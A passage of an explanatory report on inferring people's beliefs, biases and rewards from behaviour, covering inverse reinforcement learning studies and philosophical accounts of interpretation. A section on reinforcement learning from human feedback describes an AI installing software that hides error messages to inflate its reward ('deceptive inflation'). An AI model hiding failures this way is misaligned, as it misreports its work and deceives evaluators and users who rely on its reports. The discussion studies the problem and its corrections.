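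Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Each person made 45 attempts with the program's help and 45 without, with nine possible landing sites. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find the one that best explained the unassisted play. People's play best matched a game that ran more slowly than the real one. To help a player, the program calculated where each button press would have taken the lander in this slower game, then fired the thruster that would come closest to producing the same result in the real game.

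With help, people landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the lander moved 30% more slowly on average.

These results show that the help worked, but they are weaker evidence that the players had a false belief. Someone who knew how fast the lander fell but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and slowing the lander would help them too. Reddy and colleagues mention the related possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to work with. Using nine landing sites doesn't settle this, because slow reactions would cause trouble at all of them. Pausing the game and asking players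 to mark where the lander will be one second later would help distinguish a false belief from slow reactions. A player who underestimates the lander's speed should mark a point too high, while one who only reacts slowly should be about right.

### Beliefs and rewards together

Kwon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that animals are "rational but not optimal", meaning they do what is best according to their own flawed model of the world. They use a method called *inverse rational control* to look for that model and the animal's reward function.

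In one virtual-reality task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal has to steer to where it was and stop close enough to get a reward. The ground has no landmarks, only a texture that seems to flow past, so the animal has to keep estimating how far it has gone. An animal that overestimates its own speed will think it has reached the firefly before it has, and stop short.

The program first trains a neural network on simulated versions of the task to learn the best policy under many combinations of rewards, control effects and sensory noise. It then looks for the combination that makes the animal's observed actions most probable. Because a researcher can't see what the animal perceived, the program also simulates many possible perceptions and averages over them.

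Kwon and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose beliefs and rewards they had set. With 500 attempts of about 5 to 15 steps each, the program's estimates closely matched the true values. They planned to study real animals later.

The program can infer both parts, despite the impossibility results, because it considers only agents that act optimally on their beliefs and differ in a few numbers. The simulated agents all fitted that description, so the test shows that the program can find the right explanation when it is among the candidates. If a real animal stopped short because it was impatient for the reward, and none of the candidates allowed for such impatience, the program might infer that the animal overestimates its speed.

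### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing which bias a person has. They simulated demonstrators, the agents whose behaviour the program watches, on 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that gave or took away reward. One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases:

- The naive and the sophisticated one discounted hyperbolically, like Alice and Beth on their walks to lunch.
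- The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident one thought that the likeliest result of a move was even likelier than it was.
- The underconfident one made the opposite mistake.

The last two have false beliefs in this report's terms, though Shah and colleagues classify all five as biases. Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule.

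The program used a neural network as its model of the planner. In the first method, it learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method had no known rewards for its 8,000 tasks. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

Shah and colleagues then gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages their results for each group of six demonstrators.

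| How the program infers rewards | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation in place of a network | 96% | 48% |

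Over all twelve demonstrators, the two methods that learned the planner averaged 90% and 86%, compared with 67% for assuming optimality and 80% for assuming the Boltzmann rule. The second method, though, may have learned little more than how noisy the demonstrator was, because it did only about as well as whichever fixed assumption was right about the noise. The clearest evidence that a program can learn a systematic bias comes from the first method on noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it earned about 99% for both the naive and the sophisticated kind, against 77% and 75% for the Boltzmann assumption.

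Shah and colleagues reached a mostly negative conclusion. They judged that approximating the planner with a network hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. This is true for demonstrators without noise. With an optimal demonstrator, for example, exact calculation earned 98%, while the two learning methods earned 87% and 89%. With noisy demonstrators, however, exact calculation did much worse than either learning method, so the loss from using a network depends on the demonstrator.

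The first method would also be hard to use on real people, because nobody has thousands of tasks in which they know exactly what a person wants. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in every task, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

The second method needed to start near optimality. Without that start, nothing ruled out the sign-reversed explanation of an optimal agent, and the program's inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what an optimal demonstrator would do on new grids with the same rewards and different walls, getting 72% of actions right. The exact calculation got only 26% of actions right, but its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum. Selecting the program that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked almost the worst one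 at inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

### Fitting a bias with a belief, and a belief with a bias

Two couriers, Nadia and Omar, use an app that offers to pay for each job either today or next week. Both take today's payment unless next week's is at least twice as large. Nadia has a present bias, so she gives everything after today half the weight it deserves. Omar has no such bias, but wrongly believes that the app fails to make half of its later payments.

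A program that models only false beliefs will infer that both couriers distrust the app, while one that models only present bias will infer that both are present-biased. Each program fits every choice that either courier makes.

The programs then use what they have learned to work out how much each courier wants to learn Spanish. Each courier is indifferent between spending the evening at a Spanish lesson and watching a film worth $6 to them. The lesson has nothing to do with the app, and all its benefits come later.

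| | True value of the lesson | Value inferred by the false-belief program | Value inferred by the present-bias program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia (present bias) | $12 | $6 | $12 |
| Omar (false belief) | $6 | $6 | $12 |

Suppose lessons cost $9 and the program can book them in advance. The false-belief program won't book one for Nadia, who would have gained $3 by her own long-run standards. The present-bias program will book one for Omar, who will lose $3. Both programs still fit all the choices perfectly, so neither can detect its mistake from its data.

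A job from an employer Omar trusts would help tell him and Nadia apart, unlike more jobs on the same app. Omar should then accept any larger payment next week, while Nadia would still want twice as much.

A program can infer the right reward even when its explanation is wrong. If the false-belief program inferred that Nadia distrusts all later benefits, including those of Spanish lessons, it would correctly value the lesson at $12. The result depends on whether the program carries the mistake over to new situations in the same way that the person does.

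Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, but a program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### How wrong the inferred reward can be

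Skalse and Abate show that a program that assumes the Boltzmann rule will find a reward function with the right optimal policies even if the person doesn't follow that rule, as long as they take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. But if the program also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. A program that assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if the person departs from optimality at all. Even the first guarantee doesn't cover Nadia, because her bias regularly makes her choose the worse option.

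None of the three standard planners guarantees a correct reward function if the program is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or what the person thinks their actions do. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error would still give a reward function close to the true one, but they left the question open. Their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that even a tiny error can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum distance.

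For example, suppose that winning a game of chance is worth $2 to a player and losing is worth nothing. The player correctly thinks they will win half the time, so a game is worth $1 to them. The program has this value right but assumes the player thinks the chance is 51%. It could then infer that winning is worth $100 and losing is worth −$102.04, because 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 102.04 = 1. At the true chance of 50%, those rewards make a game worth −$1.02. An error of one percentage point would therefore lead the program to stop the player from playing a game they like.

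A sensibly designed program would not infer such strange rewards. If it assumed that losing was worth nothing, it would infer that winning was worth $1.96, which is almost right. The follow-up paper therefore suggests limiting the possible reward functions, but warns that the true one must remain among them. Its theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show how often small errors do serious harm. They also don't cover hyperbolic discounting, which the paper leaves as an open question.

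### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT face a version of this problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A program infers a reward function from their answers, and the developers train the system to maximize that reward.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, the system is installing software and can hide error messages from the user. If no error message appears, the evaluator can't tell whether the system left the computer alone or hid a failure.

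Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 and a failed installation −5. An evaluator who sees no error thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the result at −1. The program infers a reward of −1 for any run without a visible error and −5 for any run with one. A system whose installation has failed can therefore raise its reward from −5 to −1 by hiding the error message, even though the installation has still failed.

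Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that makes a system seem to have done better than it has. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the system gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with needless detail. They prove that if what an evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then a system that is optimal by the inferred reward but not by the true one must do at least one of these things. They also cite two studies from 2024 that found deceptive behaviour after training with evaluators who saw too little or had too little time.

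If the developers know what the evaluator believes, they can correct for it. In the example, the evaluator rates a run without a visible error 4 points above a visible failure. The developers know that the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that such a run left the computer untouched. They can work out that an untouched computer is 4/0.8 = 5 points better than a failure, and penalise the system for hidden failures too. If they wrongly thought the evaluator's figure was 50%, they would get 8 points instead of 5, but would still penalise failures, including hidden ones.

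The correction doesn't always work. If evaluators never saw an error message, no one could tell from their answers how much worse a failure is than an untouched computer. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when evaluators' beliefs are known perfectly, and that it is sometimes large enough to allow unlimited regret. In other cases, knowing the beliefs removes the ambiguity entirely.

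*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops the idea of interpreting feedback as a response to what the evaluator thinks the system did. It represents a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. If a simulated robot hand is only in front of a ball, an evaluator might mistakenly believe it has grasped the ball, and their list would then include "grasped the ball" with a high strength. Positive feedback would count in favour of grasping the ball, not of placing the hand in front of it. The work is theoretical, and developers would still need a way to find out what evaluators believe.

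Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators judge rationally given what they believe, apart from random errors, and they call this assumption optimistic. An evaluator might have a complete log but skim past the error message because the log is long. If the developers assume the evaluator saw the message, they will infer that the evaluator doesn't mind failed installations.

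## Priors stronger than simplicity

Every weekday at one o'clock, a man walks to a café that closed down last month, looks at the dark window and goes back to work. He may falsely believe that the café will be open, perhaps because he thinks the owner is only doing repairs. Or he may know that it has closed for good, but set off out of habit before thinking about lunch. Suppose an observer initially thinks the false belief is three times as likely as the habit (odds of 3 to 1).

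By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies these odds, for each new piece of evidence, by the ratio of its probability under the false belief to its probability under the habit. If both explanations predict every visit equally well, this ratio is always 1, and the odds are still 3 to 1 after a hundred visits. An observer who started at 1 to 3 would also stay there.

The visits are evidence only if one explanation predicts them better than the other. Each time the man finds the café dark, he has a reason to stop expecting it to open. If the false belief predicts each visit with a probability of 0.9 and the habit predicts it with certainty, twenty visits multiply the odds of false belief to habit by 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, leaving them at roughly 1 to 3.

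Suppose instead that the visits are uninformative, but the observer learns that the man has read the closing notice on the door. The probability of having read it is 0.05 for someone who still expects the café to open and 0.9 for someone who knows it has closed. The odds of a false belief become 3 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.9, or 1 to 6. An observer who began at 99 to 1 would still favour the false belief, at 5.5 to 1.

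Without evidence like the notice, the observer's prior determines which explanation they favor. Whether simplicity can supply that prior is disputed, and simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from the exact opposite wants. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed assumptions about what people are like that are stronger than simplicity.

### Making people mostly right

The *principle of charity* began as a rule about names. Siantonas (2023), in a thesis on interpretation, recounts an example from the philosopher N. L. Wilson. Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction and married Boudica. One man fits the first four statements and another fits only the last. Wilson takes Charles to mean the man who fits the most statements, so Charles has one false belief instead of four.

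Donald Davidson applied charity to a person's language and beliefs as a whole. If we interpret a stranger as being wrong about nearly everything, we can't work out what their words are about or which of their beliefs are false. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) quotes Davidson's aim of finding the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". No explanation of the man's visits to the café makes him all three.

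| Explanation | Acts consistently | Believes the truth | Wants something sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the café will be open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows it has closed, goes out of habit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knows it has closed, likes looking at dark windows | Yes | Yes | No |

We therefore cannot use charity to choose between the interpretations until we decide which failing is worst. Siantonas describes two recent versions of charity that lead to different choices. Robert Williams prefers the interpretation that makes people's actions most rational in light of their experience, which favours the false belief if the man has had some reason to expect the café to open. Timothy Williamson prefers the interpretation on which people know the most, which favours the habit.

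Counting truths or knowledge gives the wrong answer when somebody has misleading evidence. Suppose the café closed yesterday and its website still lists it as open. An observer who wants the man to be right will say he knows that it has closed, although he had no way to find out. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects more generally that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, nobody could even begin to worry that they might be wrong about the whole external world. McGinn thinks that is absurd.

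Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* is that we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires we suppose we would have in their circumstances (Wikipedia, *Richard Grandy*). We would have believed the website, so by this principle we conclude that the man did too.

But this makes the observer the standard, and observers have biases too. Someone who also overweights small risks may see nothing odd in buyer B's insurance. Someone who never acts out of habit may be too quick to think that the man at the café is misinformed. Two observers who would behave differently can apply the principle correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

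### Lewis's constraints

Lewis imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain, his movements and everything that has ever reached his senses. The observer has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wants to know which principles, together with the physical facts, make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. He isn't offering a practical method for working out what someone believes.

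He proposes six principles, of which two bear most directly on false beliefs and biases:

- *Charity* requires a single way of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's. Karl and the observer should also share basic values in a similar sense.
- *Rationalization* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to state this as maximising expected utility.

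The first principle allows Karl to make any mistake we would have made with his evidence. He matches us only approximately because his upbringing may also have affected how he learns and what he values. For example, he may never have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

Together, the two principles favour a false belief whenever Karl's evidence could have led him to it, because Rationalization mostly rules out a bias in how he decides. They conflict over buyer B, who counted ten red balls among a hundred but paid for insurance against drawing one as if there were more. Charity implies that B believes the chance is 10%, as we would after counting. But B also paid too little for insurance when there were 50 red balls, so an ordinary dislike of risk can't explain both purchases. Rationalization therefore favours the view that B believes something else.

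Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. In such a case, there may be no fact about which compromise is correct.

Lewis refuses to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the right principles perfectly. He writes that if somebody proved that the principles found so far allowed this, it would show that we hadn't yet found them all. He would therefore take Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a reason to look for more principles. But he offers this position as a credo, and it doesn't specify the missing principles. McCarthy, starting from Davidson's and Lewis's constraints, finds that they allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple language, if they allow any at all.

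Lewis later said more about how to choose. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) divides Lewis's mature theory into principles of *fit* and principles of *humanity*. In a simplified version, a probability function P and a utility function U fit Karl if, after any possible evidence e, he would do what has the highest expected utility according to U and P updated on e. Fit therefore depends on what Karl would do after evidence he never receives, as well as on what he actually does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a similar requirement for *consistent Bayesian interpretation*. If we interpret a system as having certain beliefs now, we should be able to interpret it as having the correctly updated beliefs after it receives new information.

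Lewis expected many interpretations to fit a person's behavior. The principles of humanity then serve as presumptions about what people tend to want and find plausible. He thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. An observer who accepts such presumptions can reject the idea that the man just likes looking at dark windows. The presumptions can be wrong about an unusual person, and Lewis allowed for exceptions.

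Elliott also stresses that Lewis did not think people were ideally rational. The theory requires people to make reasonable sense most of the time, so it leaves room for biases. But Elliott says Lewis only sketched the principles, which may not be enough to settle a close case like buyer B's.

### Judging a person by others of the same kind

In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected his earlier focus on Karl alone. His example is a model of pocket calculator in which a certain electrical state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494. One calculator is defective from the factory, so the state doesn't have its usual effects. We still say that the state stores the number in that calculator, but only because of what the state does in others of the same model.

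Suppose that reading a closing notice puts most people into a brain state that usually stops them from going. The man at the café is in the same state but goes anyway. On Lewis's revised view, he knows that the café has closed, because that state is the knowledge of the closure in people generally. His visits then result from a bias, even if a false belief would explain them better when we consider him alone.

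This is one of the few proposals that could identify a severe bias without first recasting it as a false belief, but it works only if people's brains are similar enough to compare. Lewis acknowledged that they might differ so much that Karl is the only member of the relevant kind. The observer also has to choose the kind. If the man has memory damage, comparing him with healthy people could give a different answer from comparing him with other patients.

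### Beliefs that the evidence could have produced

Another way to limit the false beliefs we attribute to people is to accept only those they could have reached from the evidence they had. This rules out most of the invented beliefs in a just-so story. If the man has read the notice and spoken to the owner, we would need a good reason to say he expects the café to open.

Economists often make a strict version of this demand by assuming a *common prior*, which means that everyone starts with the same probabilities and people disagree only because they have received different information. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of expected utility derives both from the individual's preferences.

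The assumption can lead an observer to the wrong explanation. Suppose an observer assumes that everyone starts as though they had seen two bicycle thefts in twenty years, but buyer A started as though there had been four. After ten years without a theft, the observer expects A to believe two in thirty, or 6.7%. A's actual figure is four in thirty, or 13.3%. Correct updating from the assumed prior could not produce that figure, so the observer wrongly rejects false belief as the explanation and decides that A overweights risks or dislikes them.

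A common prior also makes lasting disagreement hard to explain. A 1976 result by Robert Aumann implies that, under certain assumptions, people with a common prior can't all know that they disagree, know that the others know it, and so on. Yet people often seem to disagree openly for years.

Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, defends a related idea by asking where priors come from. Suppose two sisters both update correctly, but one starts out more worried about theft. Hanson argues that if each thinks the process that gave them their priors was just as likely to have swapped them, their priors must be the same. The sisters can therefore keep different priors only if they disagree about how they got them. One sister might think, for example, that their father made the other anxious but that her own caution came from good sense.

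Hanson's condition concerns what ideal reasoners believe about the origin of their priors. An actual buyer may never have thought about where their prior came from, so we can't infer from the argument that buyer A's prior must match everyone else's. And economists who give up the common prior don't have to accept every possible prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to refute the claim that "anything can happen" without one. An observer could survey new bicycle owners and allow only priors within the range they report, which would exclude a dogmatic prior but not buyer A's.

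Even a well-chosen limit can mislead if the person doesn't update correctly. Someone who gives too much weight to a neighbour's theft may really believe that the risk is 13.3%, although the evidence doesn't support it. The limit then shows that the person updated wrongly, but not that they lack the belief.

### Mistakes that save effort

Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. Under *resource rationality*, people make the best use of limited mental resources, so a bias is plausible if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from worse choices. An observer who uses this theory as a prior expects habit to cause small mistakes often and serious ones rarely.

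*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) gives a mathematical version of the trade-off. A person gains utility from a good choice but loses utility by departing from a reference pattern, which we can think of as their habits. Without this loss, the person maximises expected utility in the usual way.

Suppose the man's habit alone would take him to the closed café 90% of the time. Let U be how much better it would be to eat elsewhere, and λ the price of departing from habit. If we measure the departure by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the best compromise is to visit the closed café with probability

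0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(U/λ)).

This is 77% when little depends on lunch and U/λ is 1, but only 6% when he badly needs to eat before a long meeting and U/λ is 5. A man who falsely believes the café will be open has no such reason to go elsewhere on important days, unless he thinks to phone first. The observer can therefore compare ordinary days with important ones, which makes resource rationality more useful than a prior that only breaks ties.

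The dominated health plans are a difficult case for resource rationality. Adding up the costs of two plans takes a few minutes and could save an employee hundreds of dollars a year, yet people chose dominated plans even from simple menus. An observer who insists on resource rationality must say that employees find the arithmetic extraordinarily burdensome, or that they didn't expect it to be worth doing. Either may be true, but if the observer can assume that thinking is as burdensome as needed, they can explain any mistake as rational.

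Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious version, which assumes that biases were the best use of limited thinking in the environments where our ancestors lived. They accept that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but they think it would be extremely hard to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A craving for sugar may once have helped people have more children, but that doesn't show that someone who wants to lose weight is right to eat cake.

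### Looking for skilful behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed inferring beliefs and goals together from how well they explain a person's competence. Roughly, we look for beliefs and a goal that are short to describe, but by whose standards only a complicated policy could do as well as the person does. The score is

(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well) − (length of the beliefs and goal).

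Suppose a strong chess player's moves take 1,000 bits to describe, and any program that plays as well needs at least 800. If the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 200 bits, this explanation scores 600. The greedy explanation, that the player wants only to make exactly those moves, needs about 1,000 bits to list them, so it scores about zero. The indifferent explanation does no better, because all policies are equally good for someone who wants nothing. The explanation that the player is trying to lose and failing also scores poorly on Kosoy's measure, because even a very short program could lose as often.

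The same method can find a false belief. Suppose the player thinks stalemate, which is a draw, counts as a win, and skilfully steers towards it. Attributing that belief takes perhaps 10 more bits. A program of 700 bits might do as well as this player when judged by the real rules, but doing as well when judged by the mistaken rules would still take 800. The score is then 590 with the false belief and 500 without it.

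However, a player who knows the rule but forgets it in the excitement of every winning position would make the same moves. Kosoy's measure would attribute the false belief to this player too, because it favors beliefs and goals under which the person is doing well. The problem is worse for a beginner who desperately wants to win and loses every game. A 20-bit program that always makes the first legal move might do just as well, so the score for wanting to win is −180. Strong evidence of skill can reveal what somebody wants, but this evidence is missing when a bias is serious enough to remove the skill.

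### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People regularly judge each other to be irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since their theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of these *normative assumptions*, combined with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

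An appendix to the paper illustrates one possible assumption with two algorithms for Alice, the poker player who wants either to win money or for Bob to win it. Both algorithms receive her cards, the cards on the table and Bob's behaviour. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but if we knew which algorithm Alice was using, we could tell which outcome she wants.

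A similar inspection might separate a false belief from a bias. Suppose the true chance of theft is 10%. If an insurance buyer's algorithm stores the chance as 17% and uses that number to decide, the buyer has a false belief. If it stores 10% and turns it into 17% just before the decision, the buyer has a true belief but overweights it.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the labels in the algorithm mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" could contain anything, and a brain has no labels. To decide that a pattern of activity represents the 10%, we need an assumption about what makes something a belief. We might require the same activity to govern both what the buyer says about theft and which urn the buyer would match to the risk of theft. Lewis would also require it to play this role in most people. These requirements are sensible, but we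 can't establish them by inspecting one brain.

People's own judgements about their errors are easier to obtain. If the man at the café says, "I knew it had closed, I don't know why I came," most of us would decide that he went out of habit. If he says, "I thought they would have reopened by now," we would decide that he had a false belief. Both conclusions rely on the normative assumption that people's comments on their own mistakes are usually sincere and roughly right.

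Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply accepting what people say about themselves. They cite research showing that even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Buyer B might defend the insurance in the morning and call it a waste of money after hearing an argument in the afternoon. To use either judgement, an observer has to decide which conditions make a judgement trustworthy. It seems fair to inform B of the odds and unfair to wear B down until B agrees, but that distinction is itself a normative assumption.

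The distinction matters most when the observer can influence the person. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider advertising that manipulates people into buying something. One explanation is that the buyers now want the product and are choosing rationally. Another is that their preferences have not changed and the advertising has made them act against those preferences. Both explanations fit what the buyers do with and without the advertising. An observer who assumes that people are always rational must accept the first, and could then "satisfy" people by manipulating them into wanting whatever is easiest to provide.

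An obvious objection is that normative assumptions settle the answer in advance. If the observer assumes that people remember notices they have read, the observer has practically decided that the man at the café has a bias. Assuming that people often forget notices would lead to the opposite conclusion. Lewis anticipates a version of this objection. He says that Karl ought to believe what we would have believed in his place, and imagines someone replying that this is only our opinion. He responds by asking whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold.

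His reply shows that observers must make some assumption, but not that all assumptions are equally good. A better defence is that an observer can choose a general assumption before seeing the case and apply it to everyone. For example, the assumption that people usually remember notices they have read applies to thousands of people, and researchers can check it by questioning readers who have no reason to lie. We learn nothing by assuming that this man has a bias, an assumption that applies only to him. The check still requires the normative assumption that readers' answers report what they remember, but almost everybody already accepts that, whereas the assumption about this man is disputed.

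The odds at the café also depended on this kind of assumption. They shifted from 3 to 1 in favor of the false belief to 6 to 1 against it because the observer assumed that only 5% of people with the false belief, but 90% of people with the habit, had read the notice. If people often skim notices and misunderstand them, the first figure might be 50%. The odds would then be 3 × 0.5 to 0.9, or 5 to 3, and the false belief would still be the better explanation.
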